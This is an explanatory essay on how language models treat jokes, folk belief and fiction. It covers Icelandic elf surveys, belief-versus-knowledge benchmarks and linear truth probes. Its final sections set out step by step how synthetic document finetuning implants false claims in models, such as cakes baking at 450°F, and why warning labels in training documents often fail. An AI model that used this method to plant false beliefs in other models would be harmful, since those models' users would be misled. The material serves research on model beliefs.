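Some people joke when they answer surveys. Jesse Lopez and D. Sunshine Hillygus looked for them in *Why So Serious?* (2018) by asking Americans about rare personal traits and flagging those who claimed an implausible number of them. These respondents were more likely to endorse conspiracy theories, which made the theories look more popular than they were.

Joke answers to a survey distort small percentages most. If five people in a hundred sincerely think elves are certain to exist and three more tick that box for fun, the published figure rises from 5 to 8 per cent, an increase of more than half. The same three people would raise a figure of 50 per cent only to 53.

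Joke answers could explain one result in the 2023 Icelandic survey. Respondents aged 18 to 30 were the most likely to call elves impossible, at 36 per cent, but also the most likely to say they had seen one, at 7.7 per cent. About 23 per cent of this age group said they had seen objects move supernaturally, three times the share among people aged 31 to 45. Only 210 people under 30 answered, and the weighting made them count as 578, so a handful of jokers could have visibly changed the results. The respondents may also have been sincere, or the difference may be due to chance, and the published tables don't contain enough information to tell.

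Other people knowingly give wrong answers out of loyalty. Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks tested this just after Donald Trump's first inauguration and published the results in *Misinformation or Expressive Responding?* (2018). They showed Americans two photographs, one of the crowd at the inauguration and one of the visibly larger crowd at Barack Obama's in 2009, and asked some of them which had more people in it. Fifteen per cent of Trump voters chose the photograph of Trump's crowd, against 2 per cent of Hillary Clinton's voters and 3 per cent of people who hadn't voted. They could see the answer in the photographs, so most of the difference was probably a show of support.

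Not every strange survey result should be explained away like this. In a series of experiments also published in 2018, the political scientist Adam Berinsky found little sign that people who endorsed political rumours were only pretending to believe them. In Iceland, loyalty could also lead some people to call elves possible, out of affection for the stories, and others to call them impossible, because they are tired of foreigners asking. Gunnell says that Icelanders in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries were upset when foreign writers portrayed them as bumpkins who believed in elves and spirits.

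### How models handle a belief they reject

To describe a half-believed tradition, a model has to keep its own assessment of a claim separate from the view it is reporting. Suzgun, Gur and colleagues tested a simple version of this in *Language Models Cannot Reliably Distinguish Belief from Knowledge and Fact* (2025). They put each of 1,000 statements, half of them true and half altered to be false, into 13 kinds of question and gave the resulting 13,000 questions to 24 models.

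In one kind of question, the user says "I believe that", followed by a statement, and then asks whether they believe it. The right answer is yes, whether or not the statement is true. GPT-4o was right 98.2 per cent of the time when the statement was true but only 64.4 per cent when it was false. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from over 90 per cent to 14.4 per cent. The models often seem to have corrected the false statement instead of confirming that the user believed it.

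The newer models in the study scored 95 per cent on false beliefs attributed to a third person, against 62.6 per cent on the user's own false beliefs. So a model that denies elves exist should usually be able to accept that a particular Icelander believes in them, if the prompt says so.

Questions about Iceland are harder because the prompt doesn't say what Icelanders believe. The model has to work it out from surveys, jokes and travel articles, and the answer is a range of opinion instead of a yes or no. Suzgun and colleagues didn't test questions like this. The models they tested are also old by the standards of late 2026, and a current model may well have stopped correcting people who state a belief and then ask only what they said.

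### Whom models trust about spirits

*Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (Guan, November 2026) comes closer to the subject of elves. Guan ran three experiments on six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, to see how they weigh what people say about spiritual and natural matters.

The first experiment reused an international study in which people rated impressive-sounding nonsense, such as a line about "exploring the cosmos itself as an interface between faith and empathy". Some people read that a physicist had said it, others that a spiritual leader had. The human sample rated the physicist as more credible, at 4.34 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.69 for the spiritual leader. Each model gave ratings both as itself and while playing 301 of the original participants. The models rated the spiritual leader as more credible in ten of the twelve resulting comparisons, and rated the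 two speakers equally in the other two. When Guan rewrote the nonsense with words like "entropy" and "decoherence", the models rated the physicist as more credible in ten of the twelve.

The models thus seem to have judged the statements by whether the speaker suited the vocabulary, while people gave the scientist some extra credit even for mystical prose. But each style had only two statements, so other nonsense might have produced a different result.

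In the second experiment, models played people who held a religious or scientific belief but didn't know how the thing they believed in worked. They then heard that a trusted expert who shared the belief had called the mechanism either "unknown" or "a mystery". In the original human study, "a mystery" lowered confidence by 0.61 points for religious beliefs and 1.13 for scientific ones. The models' confidence in the scientific beliefs fell by between 1.01 and 1.58 points, but their confidence in the religious ones hardly changed.

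The models started with about the right level of religious confidence but then reacted differently from the people they were playing. That is a warning for anyone who wants to replace an Icelandic survey with a model playing 1,000 Icelanders. The simulated Icelanders might likewise tick "possible" as often as real ones but not share their hesitation about blowing up the rock.

The third experiment was set in an invented river village. The models saw a record of twenty weekly river forecasts by each of two villagers, one right 18 times and the other 10. One of the villagers then endorsed an explanation of a local event, such as blaming a summer fever on the goat pens or on the spirits of the burial ground. The models rated how likely each explanation was to be true from 0 to 100. The table shows how many points higher the rating was when the better forecaster endorsed the explanation than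 when the worse one did. In the second version, the prompt told the model that it had always lived in the village and that spirits exist there.

| Model | Natural cause | Spiritual cause | Natural cause, spirits exist | Spiritual cause, spirits exist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24.5 | 0.3 | 25.0 | 4.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22.7 | −0.1 | 26.9 | 6.3 |
| GPT-5 | 20.2 | 3.5 | 25.9 | 9.2 |
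| DeepSeek-V3 | 30.3 | 5.8 | 13.1 | 4.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 18.2 | 1.9 | 14.8 | 18.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.3 | 0.0 | −0.6 | 4.4 |

Five models gave weight to the better forecaster's views about goat pens but almost none to its views about ghosts. In the ordinary version, they rated spiritual explanations close to zero when nobody endorsed them, so the forecaster's endorsement may have been unable to raise those ratings. The ratings were considerably higher in the second version. Four of the five models still gave the forecaster more weight on natural causes than on spiritual ones, but Qwen no longer did.

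That seems a reasonable way to treat a forecaster, since predicting floods doesn't show that anyone knows about ghosts. But when the better forecaster credited a river spirit for the forecasts instead of a measuring post, all six models gave that villager's word less weight on natural causes too, by roughly 5 to 18 points. This is harder to defend, because the forecasting record was the same. A model that does this might discount what an Icelandic farmer knows about mudslides because the farmer also mentioned the Elf Lady.

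Guan concludes that models sort speakers and standards into "tidier domain boxes than people do". The first two experiments support this, but the third had no human participants, so it can't show that people would have made a less sharp distinction. None of the experiments asked a model to describe what a community believes. Still, a preference for tidy categories would make it harder to describe Icelandic views on elves, because an Icelander who says "probably not, but leave the rock alone" is neither simply joking nor simply stating a belief.

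### Knowing about yokai

Knowing a tradition's content is different from knowing how seriously people take it, so teaching models more folklore may not be enough. In *Do Large Language Models Know Folktales?*, Tsutsumi and Jinnai (2025) tested 31 models on yokai, the supernatural creatures of Japanese folklore, using 809 four-option questions. In one, the model must pick the day on which the *ippondatara* is particularly likely to appear, which is 20 December.

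Guessing would score 25 per cent. The best models scored about 64 per cent, among them Llama 3.3 70B and two versions of GPT-4o, which had helped to build the test. Further training on Japanese text helped some models a good deal, raising one small Llama model's score from 48 per cent to 61.

Tsutsumi and Jinnai had good reason to ask what people "often" say about a yokai, since folktales vary and questions about them have no scientific answer. But this wording leaves out whether anyone believes the tales. A model could score 100 per cent and still wrongly tell a tourist that the Japanese stay indoors on 20 December.

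The paper contains the missing information. Many townspeople in the Edo period, which ended in 1868, already regarded yokai as fictional and enjoyed them in plays, prints and children's playing cards. The government that followed suppressed rural beliefs about yokai as part of its effort to modernise the country. Today most people consider yokai fictional, though the stories remain popular. The answer to "Do the Japanese believe in yokai?" therefore depends on the place and century, and questions about these differences would be a useful addition to the benchmark.

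Icelanders show the same gap between knowledge and belief. Most respondents in 2023 thought the existence of hidden people was unlikely or impossible, yet more than half of those who described them agreed on what they look like.

### An answer about elves

Suppose a user asks, "Do Icelanders really believe in elves?" A good reply could be:

"Some Icelanders believe in elves, but most don't, and many who don't still won't rule them out. In a 2023 University of Iceland survey, about 8 per cent said the existence of elves or hidden people was certain, 12 per cent probable, 25 per cent possible, 28 per cent unlikely and 27 per cent impossible. There's no good evidence that elves exist, and belief seems to be fading. But people who'd never say they believe may still hesitate to move a rock that features in an elf story. Others tell the stories for fun or to entertain tourists."

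The reply gives the survey's own categories, so the user can see that "possible" doesn't mean "I believe". It says plainly that there is no good evidence for elves, without treating that as evidence of what Icelanders think. It also avoids the vague phrase "according to local legend". A user in a hurry needs only the first sentence, but shortening the reply to "most Icelanders won't rule out elves" would repeat the newspapers' mistake.

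A chatbot can tell a tourist that a guide who warns of drop bears is almost certainly teasing. It is harder to answer a guest in Iceland who asks, "My host says elves live in the rocks on her lawn. Is she joking?" The chatbot would be guessing, since the surveys describe a population and not this particular host. It could say, "I can't tell. Some Icelanders mean it, some are teasing, and some would rather not decide. You could ask her what happened the last time somebody tried to move the rocks." Even if the host has a story ready, the guest may still not know whether she believes it.

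## Whether models mark fiction apart from fact internally

All the evidence so far comes from what models write, but a model's answer can differ from what it worked out beforehand, as GPT-OSS-20B's did with the drone birds. To study what happens inside a model, researchers train probes on its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They have found signs that a statement is true, that it is false, or that it mentions something the model has never come across. Nobody seems to have looked for a sign that a statement is a joke, so these experiments can offer only indirect evidence about drop bears.

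### How a linear probe works

A researcher starts with statements already known to be true or false, such as "The city of Surat is located in India". The researcher runs the model on each one and records the activations at one layer, which is one of the successive stages through which the model processes text. The researcher then looks for weights, one for each activation, that make the weighted sum high for true statements and low for false ones. Finally, the researcher uses the weights to score statements that weren't used to choose them.

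The formula is:

score = h · θ + β

Here *h* is the list of activations, *θ* is the list of weights, and *β* is a constant that puts the dividing line at zero. A simple way to get the weights is to subtract the average activations of the false statements from the average activations of the true ones.

The activations in this table are made up, with two numbers for each token. Real layers produce thousands, but the arithmetic is the same.

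| Statement | Activations | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Surat is in India (true, used for fitting) | 3, 2 | 1.5 |
| Riga is in Latvia (true, used for fitting) | 5, 0 | 11.5 |
| Palembang is in the Dominican Republic (false, used for fitting) | 1, 2 | −4.5 |
| Dharān is in Ecuador (false, used for fitting) | 1, 4 | −8.5 |
| Mâcon is in France (new) | 4, 2 | 4.5 |
| Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific Ocean (new) | 10, 12 | 2.5 |

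The true statements average (4, 1) and the false ones (1, 3), so the weights are 3 and −2. The point halfway between the averages is (2.5, 2), which has a weighted sum of 3.5, so β is −3.5. The score for Mâcon is 3 × 4 − 2 × 2 − 3.5 = 4.5. This is above zero, so the probe correctly classifies the statement as true.

The statement about Bikini Bottom, the home of the cartoon character SpongeBob SquarePants, is true in the cartoon but false of the real Pacific. Its activations are far from those of the other statements, but the probe measures position along only one line, so it classifies the statement as true, with a higher score than the statement about Surat. With slightly different numbers, it would have classified the statement as false. A score of zero would not reliably mark the statement as fiction, because it could also mean that the model is unsure about a real city or that the probe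 is poor.

### A probe that can answer "neither"

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, built a probe with a third option besides true and false. They tested it on 16 open-weight models with roughly 3 to 15 billion parameters, using three datasets of about 7,000 to 8,500 statements each, on the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. Each dataset contained true statements, false statements and statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". The researchers generated the invented names with software that imitated the letter patterns of real ones, and removed any that turned up in databases or a Google search.

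They trained one probe to separate true statements from everything else, another for false statements and another for "neither". A formula called softmax then turns the three adjusted scores, *z*, into probabilities that add up to one:

p(label) = e^z(label) / (e^z(true) + e^z(false) + e^z(neither))

If the scores are 0.5 for true, −0.5 for false and 2 for neither, the probabilities are about 17, 6 and 77 per cent.

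The probe can also abstain, using a method called conformal prediction. The method uses statements held back from training to estimate what scores the correct label usually gets. For a new statement, it returns every label that remains plausible, so that the set includes the correct label at least a chosen share of the time, such as 90 per cent. A single label is a confident answer, several labels mean uncertainty, and no label means the statement is too unlike the others to classify.

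The new probe also reads the whole statement and learns which tokens carry the signal. "The city of Riga is in Latvia", for example, cannot be true or false before the word "Latvia", but earlier probes usually read only the last token, which may be just the full stop.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad compared the three-way probe with three earlier kinds of two-way probe, counting an abstention as "neither". The two-way probes did moderately well on the subject they were trained on when they read only the last token, but much worse when they had to handle every token. They transferred poorly between subjects, such as from cities to medicines, and often classified statements about invented cities as true or false with high confidence. The three-way probe did better on both familiar and new subjects. Asking the models directly was unreliable because they tended to overuse one answer. For instance,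 one version of Qwen 2.5 called far too many statements false.

The directions for truth and falsehood were also not exact opposites. The new probe scored 1.93 on a measure that would be close to 1 if they lay on a single line and can reach 2 for two directions, which is evidence against a single scale running from false to true. Probes with a "neither" class picked out the invented statements much more reliably than probes without one, which is evidence for a separate third signal.

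But the third signal is not a sign of fiction. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad chose names that appear in neither the real world nor any story, because they wanted statements the models could know nothing about. Their probe would be more useful for spotting names made up for the study, such as Staakess, than names from existing fiction, such as Bikini Bottom.

It is also unclear whether the models use this signal. Pushing activations along the direction for truth just before the final word of a statement changed the probability of the correct word more than that of a random one. The researchers tested only directions associated with truth, so the results don't show what the models do with "neither".

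### A signal for unfamiliar names

Other work gives better evidence that unfamiliarity affects models' behavior. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many components, only a few of which are active at once. In Google's Gemma 2 models, they found some components that responded to names the model could recall facts about and others that responded to names it couldn't. "Yellow Submarine" activated the first kind and "Turquoise Submarine" the second. LeBron James also activated the first kind, and Wilson Brown, an invented basketball player, activated the second. Wilson Brown is an ordinary name, so odd spelling is less likely to explain the result.

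When the researchers amplified the component for unknown names, the smallest model refused to answer almost every question about players, films, songs and cities, even about a famous basketball player. When they amplified the component for known names instead, the model made up facts about Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in larger models, but they show that an internal signal for whether a name is known can affect whether a model answers.

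A signal of unfamiliarity could help a model detect a recent hoax, but not a joke that everybody knows. Of the jokes in earlier cases, "bixonimania" should have looked unfamiliar in the spring of 2024 to any model that had not been trained on the fake papers, while "drop bear" and "jackalope" would look familiar.

A model can also recognize that something is invented, yet answer questions about it as if it were real. *Shared Imagination* (2024) describes a test in which models read paragraphs about made-up concepts. When asked whether a concept was real, they often said no, but when given a multiple-choice question about the same material, they were much less likely to choose the option saying that the concept did not exist. These models are very old now, and the test involved no jokes. Still, the result is consistent with the chatbots' answers about bixonimania, since someone who asks about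 a disease's symptoms isn't asking whether the disease is real.

### Familiar fiction and unfamiliar inventions

The statement about Bikini Bottom comes from *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025). They tested 21 open-weight models on the same three subjects and added statements from fiction. The fictional words included Roald Dahl's "snozzberry" and vocabulary from Dothraki and Na'vi, languages invented for *Game of Thrones* and *Avatar*. Dies and colleagues counted all the fictional statements as neither true nor false, because they were interested in the real world.

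In the prompting test, a model first judged whether real, true statements were true, false or neither. It then judged them again with 100 other statements in front of the question. These might be about invented cities or fictional ones, and they stood in for a world in which such statements were true. The researchers counted a retraction whenever the model had accepted a true statement the first time but not the second:

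retraction rate = true statements accepted before but not after / true statements accepted before

Suppose a model accepts 200 of 250 true statements about cities. After reading 100 statements about places like Norminsk, it accepts 110, of which 98 are among the original 200 and 12 are new. It has retracted 102 of the original 200, so the retraction rate is 51 per cent. The 12 new ones don't reduce the rate, because Dies and colleagues count them separately, as expansions.

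One of the medians they found was 51 per cent. The table shows the median retraction rates across models for two of the subjects.

| Statements placed before the question | Cities | Word meanings |
|---|---|---|
| Invented, with letter patterns like those in the real statements | 51% | 49% |
| Invented, with letter patterns like those in fiction | 53% | 67% |
| Fictional, including some that are wrong within the story | 27% | 34% |
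| Fictional, all correct within the story | 17% | 29% |

Unfamiliar inventions changed the models' other answers more than familiar fiction did. Spelling probably doesn't fully explain this, since one set of invented names imitated the fictional ones and still had a much larger effect. The ranking of effects stayed much the same when the researchers used 20 or 50 statements instead of 100.

Dies and colleagues attribute the difference to familiarity. A model that reads about Bikini Bottom can connect it with a cartoon and keep its map of India unchanged. It learned nothing in training about where Norminsk belongs, so it may treat a long list of such places as a sign that the usual map no longer applies. This account is plausible, but the experiment doesn't show how the models interpreted either list.

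The probabilities that the models gave to the names offer some support for the familiarity explanation. For statements about cities, Llama 3.3 70B gave the key words an average probability of 0.248 when they were true, 0.182 when they were fictional and about 0.021 when they were invented. The medicines were an exception to the clear pattern in the table, because the effects of fiction and invention differed less. Familiarity might explain this as well. Far fewer people have written about a treatment for "Xenovirus Takis-B" than about SpongeBob, and Llama gave the key words in the fictional medical statements a probability of only 0.064, against 0.034 for the invented ones.

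The models would go back to accepting that Surat is in India once the list was gone, so a retraction rate above 50 per cent doesn't mean they had stopped believing half of what they knew about geography. "False" and "neither" both counted as retractions, so a model may only have become readier to answer "neither" after reading a hundred lines of nonsense. Invented statements also often produced fewer expansions than fiction did, as one would expect if they made the models less willing to call anything true.

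### When only the probe changes

Dies and colleagues also ran a version of the experiment with probes and found much smaller effects. Median retraction rates stayed below 2 per cent for cities, 4 per cent for medicines and 8 per cent for word meanings.

Unlike the prompting results, these figures come from changing the probe while the model's activations stayed the same. The researchers relabelled some of the fictional or invented statements as true, retrained the probe, and checked which real statements it no longer classified as true. A low rate means that the probe's dividing line hardly moved. It doesn't show that the model resisted being misled, because the model was given no new text.

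The order of the effects was less consistent here too. For cities, fiction had more effect than invention: across all 21 models combined, the probes retracted 2.2 per cent of the true statements after the researchers labelled fiction as true, compared with 0.8 and 0.9 per cent for the two kinds of invented statement. This may be because many fictional cities are in real places. Quahog, the setting of the cartoon *Family Guy*, is in Rhode Island, so a statement about it may look much like one about a real town.

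The choice of probe also made a large difference. With a probe based on the difference between averages, as in the worked example, the biggest disturbance came from random numbers that the researchers had labelled as true, which caused retractions of 40 per cent for cities. Dies and colleagues reasonably blame the probe, since averages are easy to shift. With this probe, invented cities again had more effect than fictional ones. Anyone using only one of the two probes could have reached the opposite conclusion about cities.

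The prompting results suggest that models may handle familiar jokes differently from new ones, though this needs testing. A model that reads the Australian Museum's page on drop bears may treat it like familiar fiction and still answer correctly about koalas. In July 2023, when the Glorbo joke was new, a thread about it might have made a model less reliable about the rest of World of Warcraft. But people present jokes as fact, which they don't usually do with Bikini Bottom, and this could change the result in either direction.

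### True in the story

Researchers disagree about how to label fiction. Dies and colleagues treated a correct statement about a cartoon as neither true nor false, but Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, counted "Peter Pan can fly" as true and "Peter Pan cannot fly" as false. They trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B for five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on any one kind could separate true from false statements well in the others, so one trained on statements about planets and chromosomes also worked on statements about Peter Pan.

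This makes it risky to treat a high truth score as belief. The probes seem to respond to whether a statement is correct for its subject, and a statement about Peter Pan can be correct even though he doesn't exist. Similarly, "Drop bears eat meat" could score as true and "Drop bears eat only lettuce" as false in a model that represents drop bears as fictional. A researcher who saw only those two scores might wrongly report that the model treats drop bears as real.

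Ying and colleagues also found directions that sorted statements about fiction but were close to useless on the other subjects. Fiction therefore leaves some marks of its own in the activations. But those directions separate right from wrong *within* fiction, so they don't show that a model marks Peter Pan as unreal. (Other researchers have put the question "real or fictional?" to models in words, after further training on false documents.)

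Ordinary truth probes did badly when the prompt asked for falsehoods. In one test, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so the user expected false statements, and true ones broke the agreement. The probes scored about 0.55 at telling the two apart, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. A probe that tracked literal truth would have scored near 0 because the labels were reversed, so these probes seem to have tracked neither the facts nor the user's expectations. Two Australians swapping drop bear stories have a similar agreement, which is a reason to doubt that an ordinary truth probe would work on their conversation.

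Some of the signals also seemed to have little effect on the models' answers. In a smaller Llama model, pushing activations along the direction that worked for every subject slightly reduced the model's preference for correct answers over incorrect ones, while pushing along most of the narrower directions slightly increased it. A probe may be able to read the general direction because it combines several narrower ones that the model does use. Someone who found a "joke direction" would need to test it the same way before claiming that it explained how a model talks about jokes.

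### Stories and straight faces

If a text states that it is a story, the frame Bateson described is in the words, where a model can use it. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a factuality probe on Gemma 3 27B with and without such a frame, using yes-or-no questions with known answers.

Researchers told a model that it was opposite day and gave it two examples, one of which placed all the Fortune 500 companies in Antarctica. A probe of the model's internal activity then scored wrong answers as more factual than right ones. It had apparently learned to detect something like "the answer to give here", which is usually also the true answer. The researchers therefore trained another probe on ordinary and opposite-day examples together, so that it had to follow the facts in both.

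Even the improved probe reversed its scores in some conversations. In one, an AI explains the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. Gemma processed the AI's lines as if it had written them. Afterwards, the probe scored false answers to questions about the conversation as more factual than true ones, while its scores for basic science hardly changed. In a scripted argument between two AIs over whether they were conscious, the scores reversed each time the speaker changed. Lampinen and colleagues take this as a sign that the model was playing a role, since a real change of belief would be unlikely to reverse at every turn.

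Openly fictional stories changed the scores much less than the conversations did. After a science fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, the scores for questions about it barely moved. A story about a language model becoming conscious had a somewhat larger effect.

A straight-faced joke is more like the conversations, because nobody says it is fiction. If a user and a chatbot spend ten minutes trading advice on where to apply Vegemite to repel drop bears, a probe might then score "drop bears exist" as factual, even though the model would explain the joke as soon as the user asked in earnest. Likewise, a low score after a drop bear story labelled as fiction would be weak evidence that the model could recognise the joke without the label.

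The comparison is limited because the stories and the conversations differed in subject as well as framing. In the chakra conversation, the AI also made claims about itself. To isolate the effect of framing, a researcher could present the same claims about drop bears as a short story, a conversation between locals and a museum page.

### What a character believes

Even a perfect test for fiction would not show whether the people telling a joke believe it. Neither Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad nor Dies and colleagues asked the models who believes a statement. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) did, in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, but about characters in very short stories.

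In one story a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a co-worker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in only one of the story's two versions. The model, Mistral-7B, then reads a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk". The researchers trained two probes for each of the model's attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. One probe was trained to detect whether the statement was true, and the other to detect whether Noor believed it.

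Many attention heads carried information about what was in the pitcher. Probes on most heads did no better than chance at identifying Noor's belief, but probes on a group of heads in the middle layers were more than 80 per cent accurate. The researchers also trained a four-way probe to distinguish every combination of true or false and believed or not believed, and this worked on some heads.

The model apparently used this information. When Zhu and colleagues pushed its activations in the direction for "Noor believes this, but it is false", its accuracy on questions about mistaken characters rose from 33 to 66 per cent, but its accuracy on questions about characters who were right fell from 95 to 85 per cent. Mistral-7B is a small and very old model, and the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports evidence that representations of belief become more reliable in larger models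 and after training to follow instructions.

These probes come closer to the problem of shared jokes than truth probes do, because they separate whether a claim is true from whether somebody believes it. But Noor is mistaken, and would sincerely tell a customer who asked that the pitcher contained oat milk. An Australian guide says that drop bears exist without believing it, so a model also has to separate what people say from what they believe. In addition, the story gives evidence of Noor's belief by stating what she saw, whereas few deadpan pages about drop bears state what Australians think.

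### A direct test with jokes

A test of shared jokes would have to vary all three questions. The table gives an example of each kind of claim the test would need.

| Claim | Is it true? | Do people tell outsiders it is true? | Do the people who say it believe it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surat is in India | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| People use only 10 per cent of their brains | No | Yes | Mostly |
| Drop bears attack tourists | No | Yes | No |
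| Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific Ocean | Only in the cartoon | No | They mean the cartoon |
| Staakess is in Marbate | No such places | Nobody says it | Nobody says it |

The most useful comparison is between the brain myth and the drop bears. Both claims are false, familiar and often repeated, and they differ only in whether the people repeating them believe them. A two-way truth probe should classify both as false. A probe that could separate them would be detecting something closer to a sign of joking.

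It might also have found a difference between brains and animals. The researchers would need pairs on the same subject, such as the jackalope and the horned hares that Gessner sincerely described. The claims in each pair should also be about equally familiar to the model, which they could check with the word probabilities that Dies and colleagues used.

Researchers should then test the probe on jokes that were not in its training data. If it was trained on jackalopes and drop bears, the joke that Bielefeld does not exist would make a good test, because the city is real and a probe that had only learned to detect imaginary animals would fail. New jokes written for the experiment, some with laughing replies and some with sincere ones, could show whether the signal depends on recognising a famous name. Finding enough different jokes would be the hard part, since hundreds of sentences about drop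 bears still concern one joke, and there are far fewer well-documented shared jokes than cities.

Researchers could also adapt the method that Zhu and colleagues used for Noor. For each joke, such as the jackalope, the model would read that jackalopes live in Wyoming, that people in Douglas say so, and that they believe it. The correct labels are false, true and false. For Gessner's hares, they are false, true and true. If the researchers found a direction for belief, they could push the model's activations along it. This should change the answer to "Do people in Douglas believe in jackalopes?" but not the answer to "Do jackalopes exist?" If both answers changed, the researchers would probably have found another direction for truth.

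Such a probe would be most useful when nobody has asked the model whether something is a joke, for example while it turns the posts about Klay Thompson's bricks into a news item. If the probe found a clear sign of joking in the activations but the news item still reported a crime, the fault would probably lie in the model's instructions or in how it used that information. If the probe found no such sign, despite having worked well on other jokes, the model probably failed to detect this one.

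## What training on false or fictional documents does to a model's beliefs

A chatbot's training data contains both deadpan pages about drop bears and articles that explain the joke, so we can't tell from its answers what the deadpan pages alone would have taught it. Researchers can avoid this problem by making up a claim, generating pages about it and training a model on them. They have mostly done this to study AI safety and memory, and none of the experiments below used a shared joke. But the results are still relevant to whether a model that learns a claim in training also learns how seriously to take it.

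### How to convince a model that cakes need a very hot oven

The usual method is synthetic document finetuning, which means further training on many generated documents that treat a chosen claim as true. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used it to teach models 24 false claims, normally one claim per model. One was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the real figure is about 350°F. The procedure goes like this:

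1. The researchers start from a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true. It includes supporting evidence and some of the consequences.
2. A language model lists kinds of document that might exist in that world, such as textbooks and news articles, thinks of specific examples of each kind, and writes them. It then criticises and revises its drafts. The result is 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each.
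3. The researchers put the same short tag at the top of every document and mix in 40,000 ordinary web pages. Without these two precautions, the finished model tends to bring up the claim when nobody has asked about it.
4. They train an existing chatbot, in most of the experiments Llama 3.3 70B, to predict the next token of these documents, much as developers do in a model's original training. The chatbot gets no credit for predicting the tag itself.

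After training, the researchers remove the tag and talk to the chatbot normally. The training only rewarded the chatbot for predicting documents from a world where cakes bake at 450°F, and did not directly reward it for telling users that they do.

### Belief depth

Slocum and colleagues use three measures of belief depth, their term for how closely an implanted claim behaves like something the model learned in its original training.

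The first is generality, meaning whether the model uses the claim when answering questions about something else. They asked the cake model to write software for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long ovens last.

The second is robustness. The researchers told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense. They also gave it a text containing the claim and asked what was wrong with the text. In a third test, they had another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, argue against the claim for four turns.

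The third is internal representation, which they tested with probes. An ordinary truth probe, trained on general knowledge, classified most of the implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. They also trained a stricter probe on implanted falsehoods, implanted truths and ordinary facts, then used it to classify a claim that was not in its training data. This experiment used the smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

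The results depended heavily on how plausible the claim was to begin with.

| Kind of claim | Example | Did it survive challenges? | Did the stricter probe detect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Usually | No |
| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Usually | In two of five cases |
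| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | Usually | Yes |
| Blatant error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often not | Yes |

For most claims, the models came to believe the falsehood and held to it under pressure. Some argued back, citing details from the invented world. When made to think for longer, the reasoning model Qwen3-32B changed its position partway through in at most 10 per cent of cases.

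Blatant errors produced odder results. The model that had learned the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as a mistake when asked to criticise a text, so whether it believed the law depended on how it was asked.

Slocum and colleagues also tried putting the claims in the prompt. Persuasive prompts got the model to use a claim in related tasks, but the model often abandoned the claim when challenged. A joke on a retrieved page reaches a model in much the same way, which is a reason to treat it differently from a joke learned in training.

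Models typically began to accept a false claim after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, though blatant errors needed more. The best predictor of whether a model would accept a claim was the probability it gave to the false answer before this training, which accounted for roughly 60 per cent of the variation between claims on most measures. The model's own ratings of each claim's plausibility, on a scale from 1 to 10, were much less predictive.

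On this evidence, a belief in Glorbo would have been easy to implant in July 2023, because no model had learned anything that contradicted it. The Cwmbran roundabout record wouldn't have been much harder. It would take far more to make a model believe that Bielefeld does not exist, because that claim conflicts with other facts the model has learned, such as that trains stop there.

The stricter probe gives weak evidence that models don't store these claims exactly as they store facts. When Slocum and colleagues decomposed the probe with a sparse autoencoder, one component responded to hypothetical scenarios, so the model may represent some implanted claims somewhat like hypotheticals. But another component responded to how normal a text seemed, and the synthetic documents used words of surprise far more often than ordinary web pages do. The probe may have picked up the documents' excited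 style rather than doubt.

### Famous names and plain warnings

A careful reader gives more weight to a claim from a well-known institute than to the same claim with no named source. To test whether authority also matters in training, Slocum and colleagues had a model revise their documents in several ways. One version replaced every invented person and institution with a real, respected one. Another used believable invented ones, and a third removed people, institutions and other signs of authority.

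The changes to the documents made no real difference to how far the models accepted the claims, although replacing technical language with everyday words lowered acceptance on some tests. That replacement also made many documents vaguer, so the drop may not have come from the loss of authority. Documents worked best when they agreed with the invented world and stated its claims clearly. Those with obvious flaws, such as an unfilled "[Name Here]", did not need to look more realistic to work better.

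The next experiment gives more reason to doubt that labelling jokes keeps models from believing them. The researchers began every document with a warning that it was synthetic and meant to make a model believe something false. A longer version also listed which parts were untrue, and another described the document as "a fake document from Makebelievistan". These warnings reduced the model's belief in blatant errors but had little or no effect on its belief in more plausible claims. The model could understand the warnings. When asked whether such documents were trustworthy, it pointed to the warning and said they were false.

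Only one kind of notice prevented belief in every category. The researchers replaced the documents with conversations between a user and a chatbot, each beginning with an instruction to pretend that a set of false claims was true. When they removed the instruction, the model no longer accepted the claims. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the training changed how the model plays a role but not how it ordinarily answers. The instruction already contained the whole story, so the model may also have had less to learn. That can't fully explain the result, because some of the ineffective warnings summarised the story too.

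Ben Black's note on the Cwmbran page and the "made up" sentences in the bixonimania papers are the kind of warning that is ineffective in training. They should work when a model can read the whole page and is asked whether to trust it. But during training, a model could learn a plausible claim along with the note that it is false, and later repeat only the claim.

### Two older experiments in which the source mattered

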